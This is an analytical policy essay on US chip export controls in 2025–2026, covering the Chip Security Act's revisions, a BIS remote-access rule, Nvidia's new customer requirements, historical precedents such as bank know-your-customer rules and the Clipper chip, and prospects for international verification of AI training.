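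### How the Chip Security Act changed

The text had softened long before the scandal.

| Version | Deadline for the main requirement | What exported chips would need | Could audits replace a signal from the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | A mechanism that carries out location verification | Not explicitly |
| August 2025 draft | 1 year | A mechanism that permits location verification | Yes |
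| March 2026 committee text | 1 year | A mechanism that shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern" | Yes |
| Defence bill, December 2026 | Final text unpublished on 4 December | Location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Faisal | Apparently yes |

The original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day it became law. Huizenga kept those words in the August 2025 draft, and they remained in the committee's text in March 2026. The main provision therefore never required technology that didn't exist, which weakens the industry's complaint that Congress might mandate something infeasible. But the phrase also gives the Commerce Department so much discretion that officials could leave out electronic checks if they decided that only paperwork and site visits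 were feasible.

The longer deadline fixed a weakness, since critics cited by CSIS had called six months unrealistic, and Avellar and Grunewald thought delay-based location checks could be ready in about a year. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, and points out that Commerce could act sooner. The industry may well have asked for more time, but independent estimates suggest it needed some. If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline, the main requirement will be due by December 2027.

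By March 2026 the drafters had also made the location check easier to satisfy. The original bill required location verification in general. The committee's text required only reliable evidence of whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination, and only "to the maximum extent practicable". A system could meet this standard without being able to tell two data centres in Singapore apart. IAPS had recommended much the same narrowing in 2024. The change does little to hinder the search for chips smuggled to China, but it would matter more to a regulator who wanted to know which building held each chip.

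Letting companies use audits is riskier. Huizenga's August draft gave four examples of acceptable mechanisms: on-site audits or inventories, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, timed signals to a landmark server, and any other method the Commerce Secretary considers reliable enough. The committee's version has a similar list, and Commerce decides which option applies, according to Rehman. This flexibility solves the problem of data centres that keep their machines offline, but it would also let the department accept audits at sites where a chip could easily answer a signal.

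Rehman mainly objects to the word "periodic", because audits on a predictable schedule give a smuggler time to prepare. An unannounced check of 29 randomly chosen chips would probably expose a site missing a tenth of its chips, but a scheduled inspection of every chip might find no gaps if the owner borrowed replacements for the day. The August draft also doesn't require auditors to have each chip authenticate itself, a step that would expose dummy servers like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

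The August draft kept the bill's version of a chip registry as an option, letting the Commerce Department record where exported chips are and who uses them. Beside this power, the drafters left a question in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" They hadn't settled whether companies would report on each shipment or only on each licence. In its 2026 estimate, the Congressional Budget Office still expected companies to supply information on request, so some power to collect records probably remained in the committee's bill.

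Both 2025 versions left the more ambitious controls to later studies. The original gave the department a year for its study and then up to two years to require whatever it chose. The August draft narrowed the study but doubled the time for it to two years, so any improvements could come as late as four years after the act became law, or December 2030 if Congress passed such a version in December 2026. The draft also set the deadline for reporting the study's results a year before the deadline for the study, a sign that it was unfinished.

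The August draft also dealt with the fear that buyers would turn to foreign chips, by requiring officials to measure the disputed loss of sales. The Commerce Secretary would have to assess foreign competitors every year and could extend US export controls to their chips. If those controls failed because foreign chips were too plentiful, the Secretary could waive the act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice and figures to justify the decision.

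### A limit on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced Nvidia chips could still use them remotely in other countries' data centres. On 15 November 2026, three days after Johnson spoke of a developing consensus, BIS released an interim final rule to restrict this remote access.

BIS normally writes its own rules, but its press release said that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). A shortage of staff at BIS therefore need not stop a rule that the White House badly wants, because other parts of the government can draft it.

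The rule covers both renting and exporting chips. An overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). The requirement took effect on 19 November, but data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Companies also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS said "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", as Martin reported.

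The points come from a measure that BIS already uses in its chip controls. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number the chip works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 points

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The newer Nvidia B200 scores about 36,000 points, so the same limit allows only about 330 of them. Because the limit applies to total performance rather than the number of chips, it doesn't loosen when Nvidia releases a faster chip.

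The limit is low by the standards of leading AI companies. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 760 of them would perform about 9.6 × 10^24 in a year, just under the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. A training run of 10^26 operations would take these chips more than ten years. A Chinese company could still use that many chips for research, fine-tuning or running a finished model for its customers.

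A developer might get round the limit by splitting its work across data centres. In Faisal's account, the limit applies to what a data centre supplies to Chinese firms. If each data centre counts separately, a company could rent just under 760 H100s at each of about 40 sites, which would give it the 29,000 chips needed to train a 10^26 model in 100 days. It would face the usual difficulties of training across many sites and would have to find 40 operators willing to rent to it, but officials looking at one data centre at a time wouldn't notice.

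The rule doesn't formally require data centres to verify every customer, but it gives them a strong reason to check. A data centre can't tell whether it has crossed the limit unless it knows which customers are headquartered in China and how much computing power each one rents. If a customer is a newly formed company in Singapore, the data centre needs to find out who controls it. This is cloud customer verification for a narrower purpose than BIS intended in 2024.

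| | Cloud rule proposed in January 2024 | Remote-access rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Hackers, and foreigners training large models | Chinese firms using chips they can't import |
| Who has to act | American cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Overseas data centres, and exporters to five countries |
| Whose identity matters | Every foreign customer | Companies headquartered in China |
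| Minimum size | None for identity checks | 12 million points |
| What happens to a large customer | The provider reports certain AI training | The data centre needs a licence |
| Status in December 2026 | No final rule | In force, with a transition period for some data centres |

The newer rule addresses many complaints about the old one. A minimum size exempts bloggers and small businesses, and a focus on China spares most customers in allied countries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked for checks limited to "countries of concern", and Egan and Heim had recommended a computing threshold in 2023. The 2026 rule therefore benefited from earlier criticism, as the design-flaw explanation predicts, but BIS could have made the same changes in 2024.

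The rule is also tougher than the old proposal because it can block customers, not just identify them. Its weak point may be its legal basis. Nvidia has urged Congress to authorise the rule by statute, and the Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit powers to impose such controls. This suggests at least some doubt about whether existing export-control law covers services delivered over a network.

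The new export licences also affect businesses that have done nothing wrong. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported efforts to catch smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region". By early December, it was too soon to know how many licences BIS would grant or how long applicants would wait.

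### Nvidia changes its terms

Nvidia had begun to limit its partners' Chinese business before the rule appeared. On 3 November the *Financial Times* reported that the company was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms (cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). CNBC reported that after the rule came out, companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds they wouldn't supply any if even part of the capacity went to Chinese firms (cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

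That is stricter than the rule, which allows some Chinese customers without a licence. The sellers may have found a complete ban easier to enforce, because checking that a data centre has no Chinese customers is simpler than measuring how much each customer uses. A seller that misjudged the amount might also attract investigators.

Nvidia also began requiring neoclouds to say who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal describes. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirement. If the report is accurate, neoclouds must now disclose their customers to a private supplier, though no US rule had required cloud companies to check all their foreign customers. Nvidia also has commercial reasons to want the lists, because its chips are scarce and knowing the final users helps it decide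 which neoclouds to favour. Nobody outside the company can check whether it searches the lists carefully for Chinese shell companies or mainly uses them to find the best customers.

The clearest change came on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Stanciuc reported that the software's records feed into BIS audits and that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia also created a chief compliance officer role, which will report to both Huang and the board. Bloomberg described the overhaul as a departure from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

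The requirement covers foreign companies that rent out chips but not those that buy chips for their own use. This is a large gap, because a smuggler's front company could present itself as a manufacturer or a research firm. The Chip Security Act would apply to exported AI chips whatever the buyer's business, so the voluntary scheme is a poor substitute for it.

Still, the announcement offers some evidence about whether buyers will accept tracking. Rudometkin said that International Computer Concepts would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. Supporters of location verification had predicted that buyers would accept checks in return for access in this way. But Rudometkin works for an American reseller that wants to make sales. A Malaysian ministry might be less willing to let Nvidia and BIS know where its chips are.

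Nvidia also had less reason than a year earlier to fight a law restricting its sales to China, because it had fewer sales there to protect. According to Faisal's report on the defence bill, the company had stopped selling the H200 in China and had told investors to expect no Chinese revenue, although it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the latest quarter.

### Scoring the revival

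The speed of these actions favours lost demand as the explanation. The remote-access rule took effect four days after its release, whereas the 2024 cloud rule was still not final after more than two and a half years. Scott endorsed the chip bills three weeks after Huang's resignation. In both cases politicians drew on ideas that had been around for years, which broadly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

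Passing a measure quickly doesn't show that it works. By early December, no law had required a chip to pass a location check, and data centres with large Chinese customers still had more than two months to comply with the rental limit. The technology was more convincing in 2026 than in early 2025, because Nvidia's software had by then been in use for a year. But engineers had already demonstrated a location check on an H100 in 2025, and nobody published a major advance between July and December 2026, when the act's prospects improved most.

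The choice of measures also partly supports the lost-demand explanation. The reports on large training runs that BIS proposed in 2024 were cheap and needed no new technology, yet they did not return with the China measures. Identity checks on all foreign customers of American cloud companies did not return either, though Ansari rates them as no less ready than software-based location checks. The purpose of these measures explains their absence better than their maturity or cost does.

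Technical maturity still mattered among tools aimed at China. A chip that shut down on reaching Shenzhen would hurt smugglers more than one that only reported its location. Yet lawmakers didn't demand off switches even at the height of the November scandal, and later drafts of the Chip Security Act state that the act doesn't require them. The security risks Nvidia had described and the lack of proven hardware remained good reasons to leave them out. The lost-demand explanation alone would not have predicted this restraint.

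The softening of the act is harder to attribute to either lost demand or design flaws. The longer deadline, the narrower question about a chip's location, and the option of audits all addressed reasonable technical objections, but allowing audits also gave companies a way to avoid electronic checks that would work. Weak demand may explain why the drafters made these concessions in the summer of 2025, but not why the bill still seemed to allow "inventory monitoring" in December 2026, when Congress was eager to look tough on Nvidia. Perhaps lawmakers thought the flexibility made sense, or nobody wanted to reopen a text that both parties had accepted.

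The other two bills in the package suggest that bargaining helped weaken the Chip Security Act. In July, senators cut the AI Overwatch Act's sales ban from two years to 18 months. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, so that companies such as ASML would need permission to service certain machines in China instead of facing a complete ban. No technical obstacle prevents either of the original bans. If lawmakers weakened them to win votes or placate allies, they may have weakened the Chip Security Act for similar reasons.

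Nvidia's conduct fits the lost-demand explanation best. In September it was reportedly trying to get the chip provisions removed. By the end of November it was imposing location checks on some of its customers and asking Congress to put the remote-access rule into law. It didn't publish a trial showing that location checks fail, which would have been the strongest argument against requiring them. Faisal reported that at the Senate hearing, Senator Jim Banks asked Huang how Nvidia could now support limits on sales after spending $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act.

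In May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of chip diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

Nvidia's requirement shows that at least one form of tracking was practical enough to demand from foreign customers. The change of position doesn't prove that the company's earlier objections were insincere, since Nvidia announced the requirement the day before House members questioned Huang in private and may have hoped to head off a stricter law.

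### Demand for what?

The demand that returned in 2026 was for keeping American chips away from China. In his opening statement, Scott complained of smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and remote access, and named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He described AI as a race the United States had to win. Someone who thinks this way has good reason to track chips abroad, but little reason to slow down or inspect American AI companies.

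Advocates made the same case. When the three bills entered the Senate package in July, Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* called it a major step towards protecting America's "competitive edge in AI". The 2025 shift had put competitiveness ahead of regulation, and by late 2026 competitiveness had become an argument for location verification. Congress could keep its 2025 priorities and still support location verification if it concluded that smuggling threatened them.

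The measures would therefore do little to oversee AI development in the United States. Neither the Chip Security Act nor the remote-access rule would require a company in California to report training a model on its own chips, whatever the model's size. Some of the tools could later be used for domestic oversight, since a chip whose identity can be verified in Malaysia can also be verified in California, but the June 2026 amendment expressly exempted chips in the United States.

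Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants both kinds of control. At the hearing she said the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. She then said that, whatever people thought of AI regulation, she hadn't met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States.

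## What would revive the proposals that have not returned?

In early December 2026, four of the original proposals still had no legal mandate: on-chip limits on use, training-run verification, a full chip registry and general identity checks on cloud customers. If they stalled for lack of political demand, each should return once enough politicians want what it does, but if their designs were flawed, some will not return, even in a crisis, until somebody fixes them.

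| Proposal | Prediction if only demand was missing | Prediction if the design was flawed | Likely condition for a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| General checks on cloud customers | Return within months of a serious attack involving rented chips | Return for large customers only | A disaster that investigators trace to an anonymous customer |
| Full chip registry | Returns when officials want a count of all chips, including those in the United States | Returns for newer chips that can prove their identity, and later or never for older ones | Location checks that need a complete list of chips |
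| On-chip limits on use | Return in the next big scare | Stay away even then, until chips have survived attacks by their owners | Published attack tests, and terms that foreign buyers accept |
| Training-run verification | Enters use soon after the United States and China sign an agreement | Any early agreement relies on cruder checks | An agreement, after years of funded engineering |

The two explanations' predictions differ most for on-chip limits and training-run verification, which both need unfinished technology. Cloud checks and a registry could return under either explanation, so the form they take will be better evidence of which explanation is right than the fact that they returned.

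### A bank rule that came back

American banks had a similar fight over customer checks. In December 1998, the four federal agencies that supervised banks and savings institutions proposed a "know your customer" rule. It would have required banks to establish who their customers were, where their money came from and what transactions were normal for them, then watch their accounts and report anything suspicious. The FDIC's withdrawal notice, *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999), reports that 254,394 people and organisations commented and only 105 were in favour. The Federal Reserve received over 17,000 comments and the OCC (1999), which supervises national banks, over 16,000, nearly all of them hostile.

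Most commenters on the FDIC's "Know Your Customer" proposal were private citizens who saw it as an invasion of privacy. They also said the agency had no authority to issue it, banks would pass on the cost and criminals would evade the rule. Cloud companies and their allies made much the same objections in 2024. Banks also told the FDIC that they would lose customers to financial firms the rule didn't cover. The Senate urged regulators to drop the proposal, according to the press story *FDIC Leader Ready To Forgo Proposed Rules* (Media Awareness Project). On 23 March 1999, 15 days after comments closed, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS announced in a joint statement, *Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rule* (1999), that they were withdrawing the proposal.

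Congress required customer identification 31 months later, in section 326 of the Patriot Act. President George W. Bush signed the act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Section 326 ordered the Treasury and financial regulators to write the rules. The Treasury Department's *Customer Identification Programs for Banks* sets out the rules for banks, which had to comply by October 2003.

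| | 1998 proposal | 2003 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Bank determines who the customer is | Bank verifies identity, as far as is reasonable, and keeps records |
| Source of funds | Bank determines it | No such duty |
| Normal transactions | Bank predicts them and watches for departures | No such duty |
| Terrorist lists | No such duty | Bank checks customers' names |
| Competitors | Outside the banking agencies' rule | Matching rules for brokers, mutual funds and futures firms |
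| Legal basis | Agencies' existing powers | Explicit order from Congress |

Regulators received only about 500 comments on the new version, mostly from the industry, and most commenters accepted its general approach. They then dropped some of the requirements banks had found most burdensome. They also excluded services such as cheque cashing and wire transfers when the customer had no account.

Political demand explains the timing, because checking a customer's identity was no easier in 2001 than in 1999. It isn't clear that the checks would have prevented the attacks, since the 9/11 Commission's staff later found that the hijackers had opened American bank accounts in their own names, using their passports. But the earlier criticism evidently affected the design, because the rule came back without its most intrusive parts and addressed the complaints about competition and legal authority.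 In 2016 the Treasury restored some of what regulators had left out, telling banks to find out who owned their corporate customers and to understand what each account was for.

If general cloud checks follow the same path, Congress will order them after a disaster, and they will cover identity but leave out duties such as BIS's annual certifications. They could still take two years to come into force. The comparison is weaker on competition, because Congress could put every American financial firm under matching rules but can't do the same for foreign cloud companies. A customer who dislikes the checks could rent abroad.

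### A chip that didn't

The Clipper chip is a closer precedent for on-chip limits. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced this encryption chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for telephones. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Police with authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen to the call. Private companies didn't have to use the chip, but the administration hoped its own purchases would make Clipper the standard.

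Civil-liberties groups and technology companies objected, partly because foreign customers were unlikely to buy telephones that the US government could tap. Then in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a design flaw in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. Before each call, a Clipper chip sent a block of data that police would need to find the key. The receiving chip would not work unless this block passed a test, but the test used only a 16-bit checksum, so one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took roughly 40 minutes on average with the hardware Blaze tested. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but police could not use the block to find the key.

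Engineers could have lengthened Clipper's checksum. The Clinton administration instead spent several years promoting looser versions of key escrow, and none became a general requirement. The September 11 attacks revived checks on bank customers but didn't revive Clipper. Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encryption products after the attacks, but he dropped the plan within weeks, and the Patriot Act didn't include it.

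Demand for wiretaps had continued in the meantime. In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap. This gave officials much of the access they wanted, so they had less need for a chip in the phone itself. By 2001, people could also download strong encryption software from anywhere in the world, so a rule for American products would have missed many users.

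Like Clipper, on-chip limits work against the device's owner and make foreign buyers suspicious. But a requirement on AI chips would be much harder to avoid, because an H100 can't be downloaded the way encryption software can, and few companies make anything comparable.

Two cases can suggest what to look for, but they can't show how likely a shelved proposal is to return. Even in a random sample of shelved technology rules, one return in two would be compatible with a true return rate of anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. These two weren't picked at random, since opponents of chip controls tend to cite Clipper and supporters of cloud checks tend to cite banks.

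### Who wants safety verification?

An anti-smuggling campaign doesn't naturally create demand for training-run verification. That demand depends on governments wanting to limit AI development and not trusting one another to do so. Several appeals in November 2026 nearly met these conditions.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Governments could meet that request by testing finished models, without inspecting chips.

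Participants in Barbados also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Their priority was to get more chips, which could be the basis of a bargain in which countries accept oversight in return for them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons accepted inspections and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues for a similar arrangement in AI that would combine wide access to models with safeguards in the chips and an international body comparable to the one that inspects nuclear sites. A regional pool would be a practical place to try this, because a single operator could accept monitoring as a condition of receiving the chips.

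The Paris Call for AI safety and security, of 9 November, has more powerful backers. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). They agreed that no state or company could manage all the risks alone (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said the document lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The United States, China and Nvidia didn't sign, so the signatories can't add a new function to most AI chips. Microsoft could at least check its large cloud customers without waiting for a law.

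Any serious agreement would have to include the United States and China. In September, fear of catastrophic AI risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between the two presidents, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Records of training runs wouldn't help to check such a promise, because they can't show whether an officer approved a missile strike.

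A deal to slow AI development would need these proposals. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. Washington would then have to treat chip controls as a bargaining tool and be willing to relax them. That is hard to reconcile with the view in Congress that AI is a race to win.

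Researchers are preparing for the possibility. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by 12 American, Chinese and other authors, covers what the two countries could verify and what they could learn from past cooperation. The same month, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on the most advanced AI can be verified and independently audited. Similar academic interest in 2023 didn't lead any government to adopt Shavit's scheme.

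American voters may be a better source of demand. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll from early October in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was too slow. But the poll didn't ask whether they wanted inspectors in data centres, and poll answers are weaker pressure than a quarter of a million letters to a bank regulator. Industry leaders disagree. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). An agreement that several executives signed with Trump in September dealt mainly with self-regulation.

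Even if political demand rose suddenly, on-chip mechanisms would take years to develop and deploy. CNAS estimated that development alone would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. If governments started funding the work in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035, years after the November 2027 date by which Guterres wants a framework. Ansari also warns that the time left to act is shrinking, because a rule that binds a few chipmakers works only while a few chipmakers dominate.

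An agreement in the next few years would therefore have to use existing tools such as site inspections and power monitoring, and even these need some work. For example, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training. A government that wanted an agreement could fund that study now.

### Controls on models instead of chips

Concern about dangerous AI returned to Washington in 2026, but officials acted on finished models. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would share their most advanced models with the government before release. Ten days later BIS used export controls to shut down access to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent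 it sets*. The BIS order also covered Mythos, and access returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials had approved a wider launch by 8 July.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a licensing system in all but name. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he describes President Biden's 2023 requirements for AI and cloud companies as small by comparison. The government hadn't published its framework by October, and Conner (2026) pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

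Some demand for oversight of American developers came back, but reports on training runs and checks on cloud customers didn't. A simple version of the lost-demand explanation doesn't easily explain this. The government had found a quicker way to get what it wanted, which was to ask developers for access. Only a few American companies build the most advanced models, and asking them doesn't require a new chip, a new database or a vote in Congress. In the threshold model, an easier substitute lowers the value of compute governance even while concern about AI is rising. Telephone wiretaps lowered the value of the Clipper chip in much the same way.

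The substitute works well for a large American company that wants to sell its model and will tell the government about it, but badly for one that trains a model in secret or uses it only internally. It can't reach a foreign laboratory with no American business. Publication also limits the substitute. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

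Chip controls don't solve all of these problems either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. No practical limit on computing power would catch a job that small. Gomes suggests restricting the work done on chips whose compliance can't be verified, but this would require hardware that is still in development and wouldn't cover the ordinary computers that already run small models.

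Model-level controls fall furthest short when rival governments need to verify an agreement. Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's list of dangerous models, and a tester can examine only the models it receives. Chips and electricity use are among the few things an outsider could measure.

Model controls might bring back parts of compute governance. Developers need to know in advance whether the government will review their model, and Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability. If officials chose computing power, they would soon need reports on training runs, and perhaps a way to check them.

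The Anthropic case also gives AI companies a reason to identify their users. Chris McGuire, the former US official, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the order came in a private letter restricting access from abroad or by foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that can't tell which of its users are foreign may have to block everyone. If BIS uses this power again, developers may start verifying their customers' nationality themselves. That would weaken the main objection to the 2024 cloud rule, which was that providers would end up checking all their customers.

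### Could tools for catching smugglers oversee AI development?

The 2026 measures could leave behind equipment and practices that an international inspector would need: servers that time replies from chips, signed proof of a chip's identity, export records, and data centres that know who their large customers are. The most obvious gap is geographic. Gomes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in the United States and about 15 percent in China. If those shares still hold, a system that exempts chips in the United States and has no access to China would cover only about a tenth of the total.

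Congress could remove the American exemption with one sentence of legislation if it were willing to oppose the companies affected. But an inspector would still need workload records or the snapshots Shavit proposed to tell whether 30,000 chips in one building were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Other governments would also have to trust the records. Nvidia runs the software, and BIS uses the results to keep chips from China. Chinese officials would have good reason to refuse inspections that relied on either. A treaty would need software that both sides could examine and an independent body to hold the data.

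Using the tools for a second purpose could also make them less effective for the first. Foreign buyers may accept a location check because Nvidia and BIS tell them it is only for finding smuggled chips. If the US government later used the same software to inspect their AI work, that would seem to confirm opponents' warnings about built-in controls, and buyers might resist the next update. Congress could reduce this risk by specifying in law how officials may use the data and requiring a new vote before any other use.

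### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | What would be informative |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Final text of the defence bill | Whether Commerce may keep a record of exported chips, and whether chips in the United States are exempt |
| 3 January 2027 | New Congress begins, and bills that haven't passed lapse | Whether members introduce AI safety bills with reports on training runs or cloud checks |
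| 17 February 2027 | Data centres above the remote-access limit must comply | Whether BIS tells them how to identify Chinese-owned customers |
| November 2027 | Guterres's deadline for a global framework | Whether governments agree to count chips or check training runs |
| December 2027, if Congress enacts the Chip Security Act with a one-year deadline | Commerce must require a security mechanism | Whether it chooses timed signals, audits or company certificates |

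Commerce's choice of mechanism matters most for the registry. If it requires timed signals, officials will need a current list of the chips that should reply, and that list would provide much of a registry for exported chips. If it accepts certificates from companies, it could comply with the act without compiling such a list. Choosing certificates would count against the design-flaw explanation unless Commerce also published evidence that timed signals had failed.

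The best test for general cloud checks would be an attack or accident that investigators trace to rented chips. If Congress did nothing for a year or two afterward, lost demand would look like a poor explanation, given how quickly Congress acted on banks after the attacks in 2001.

On-chip limits and training-run verification have no such dates. Progress would show first in research budgets and in published attempts to break the hardware. If Congress required on-chip limits before anyone had tried to break them, that would contradict what the design-flaw explanation predicts, though the chips might still fail once their owners attacked them.
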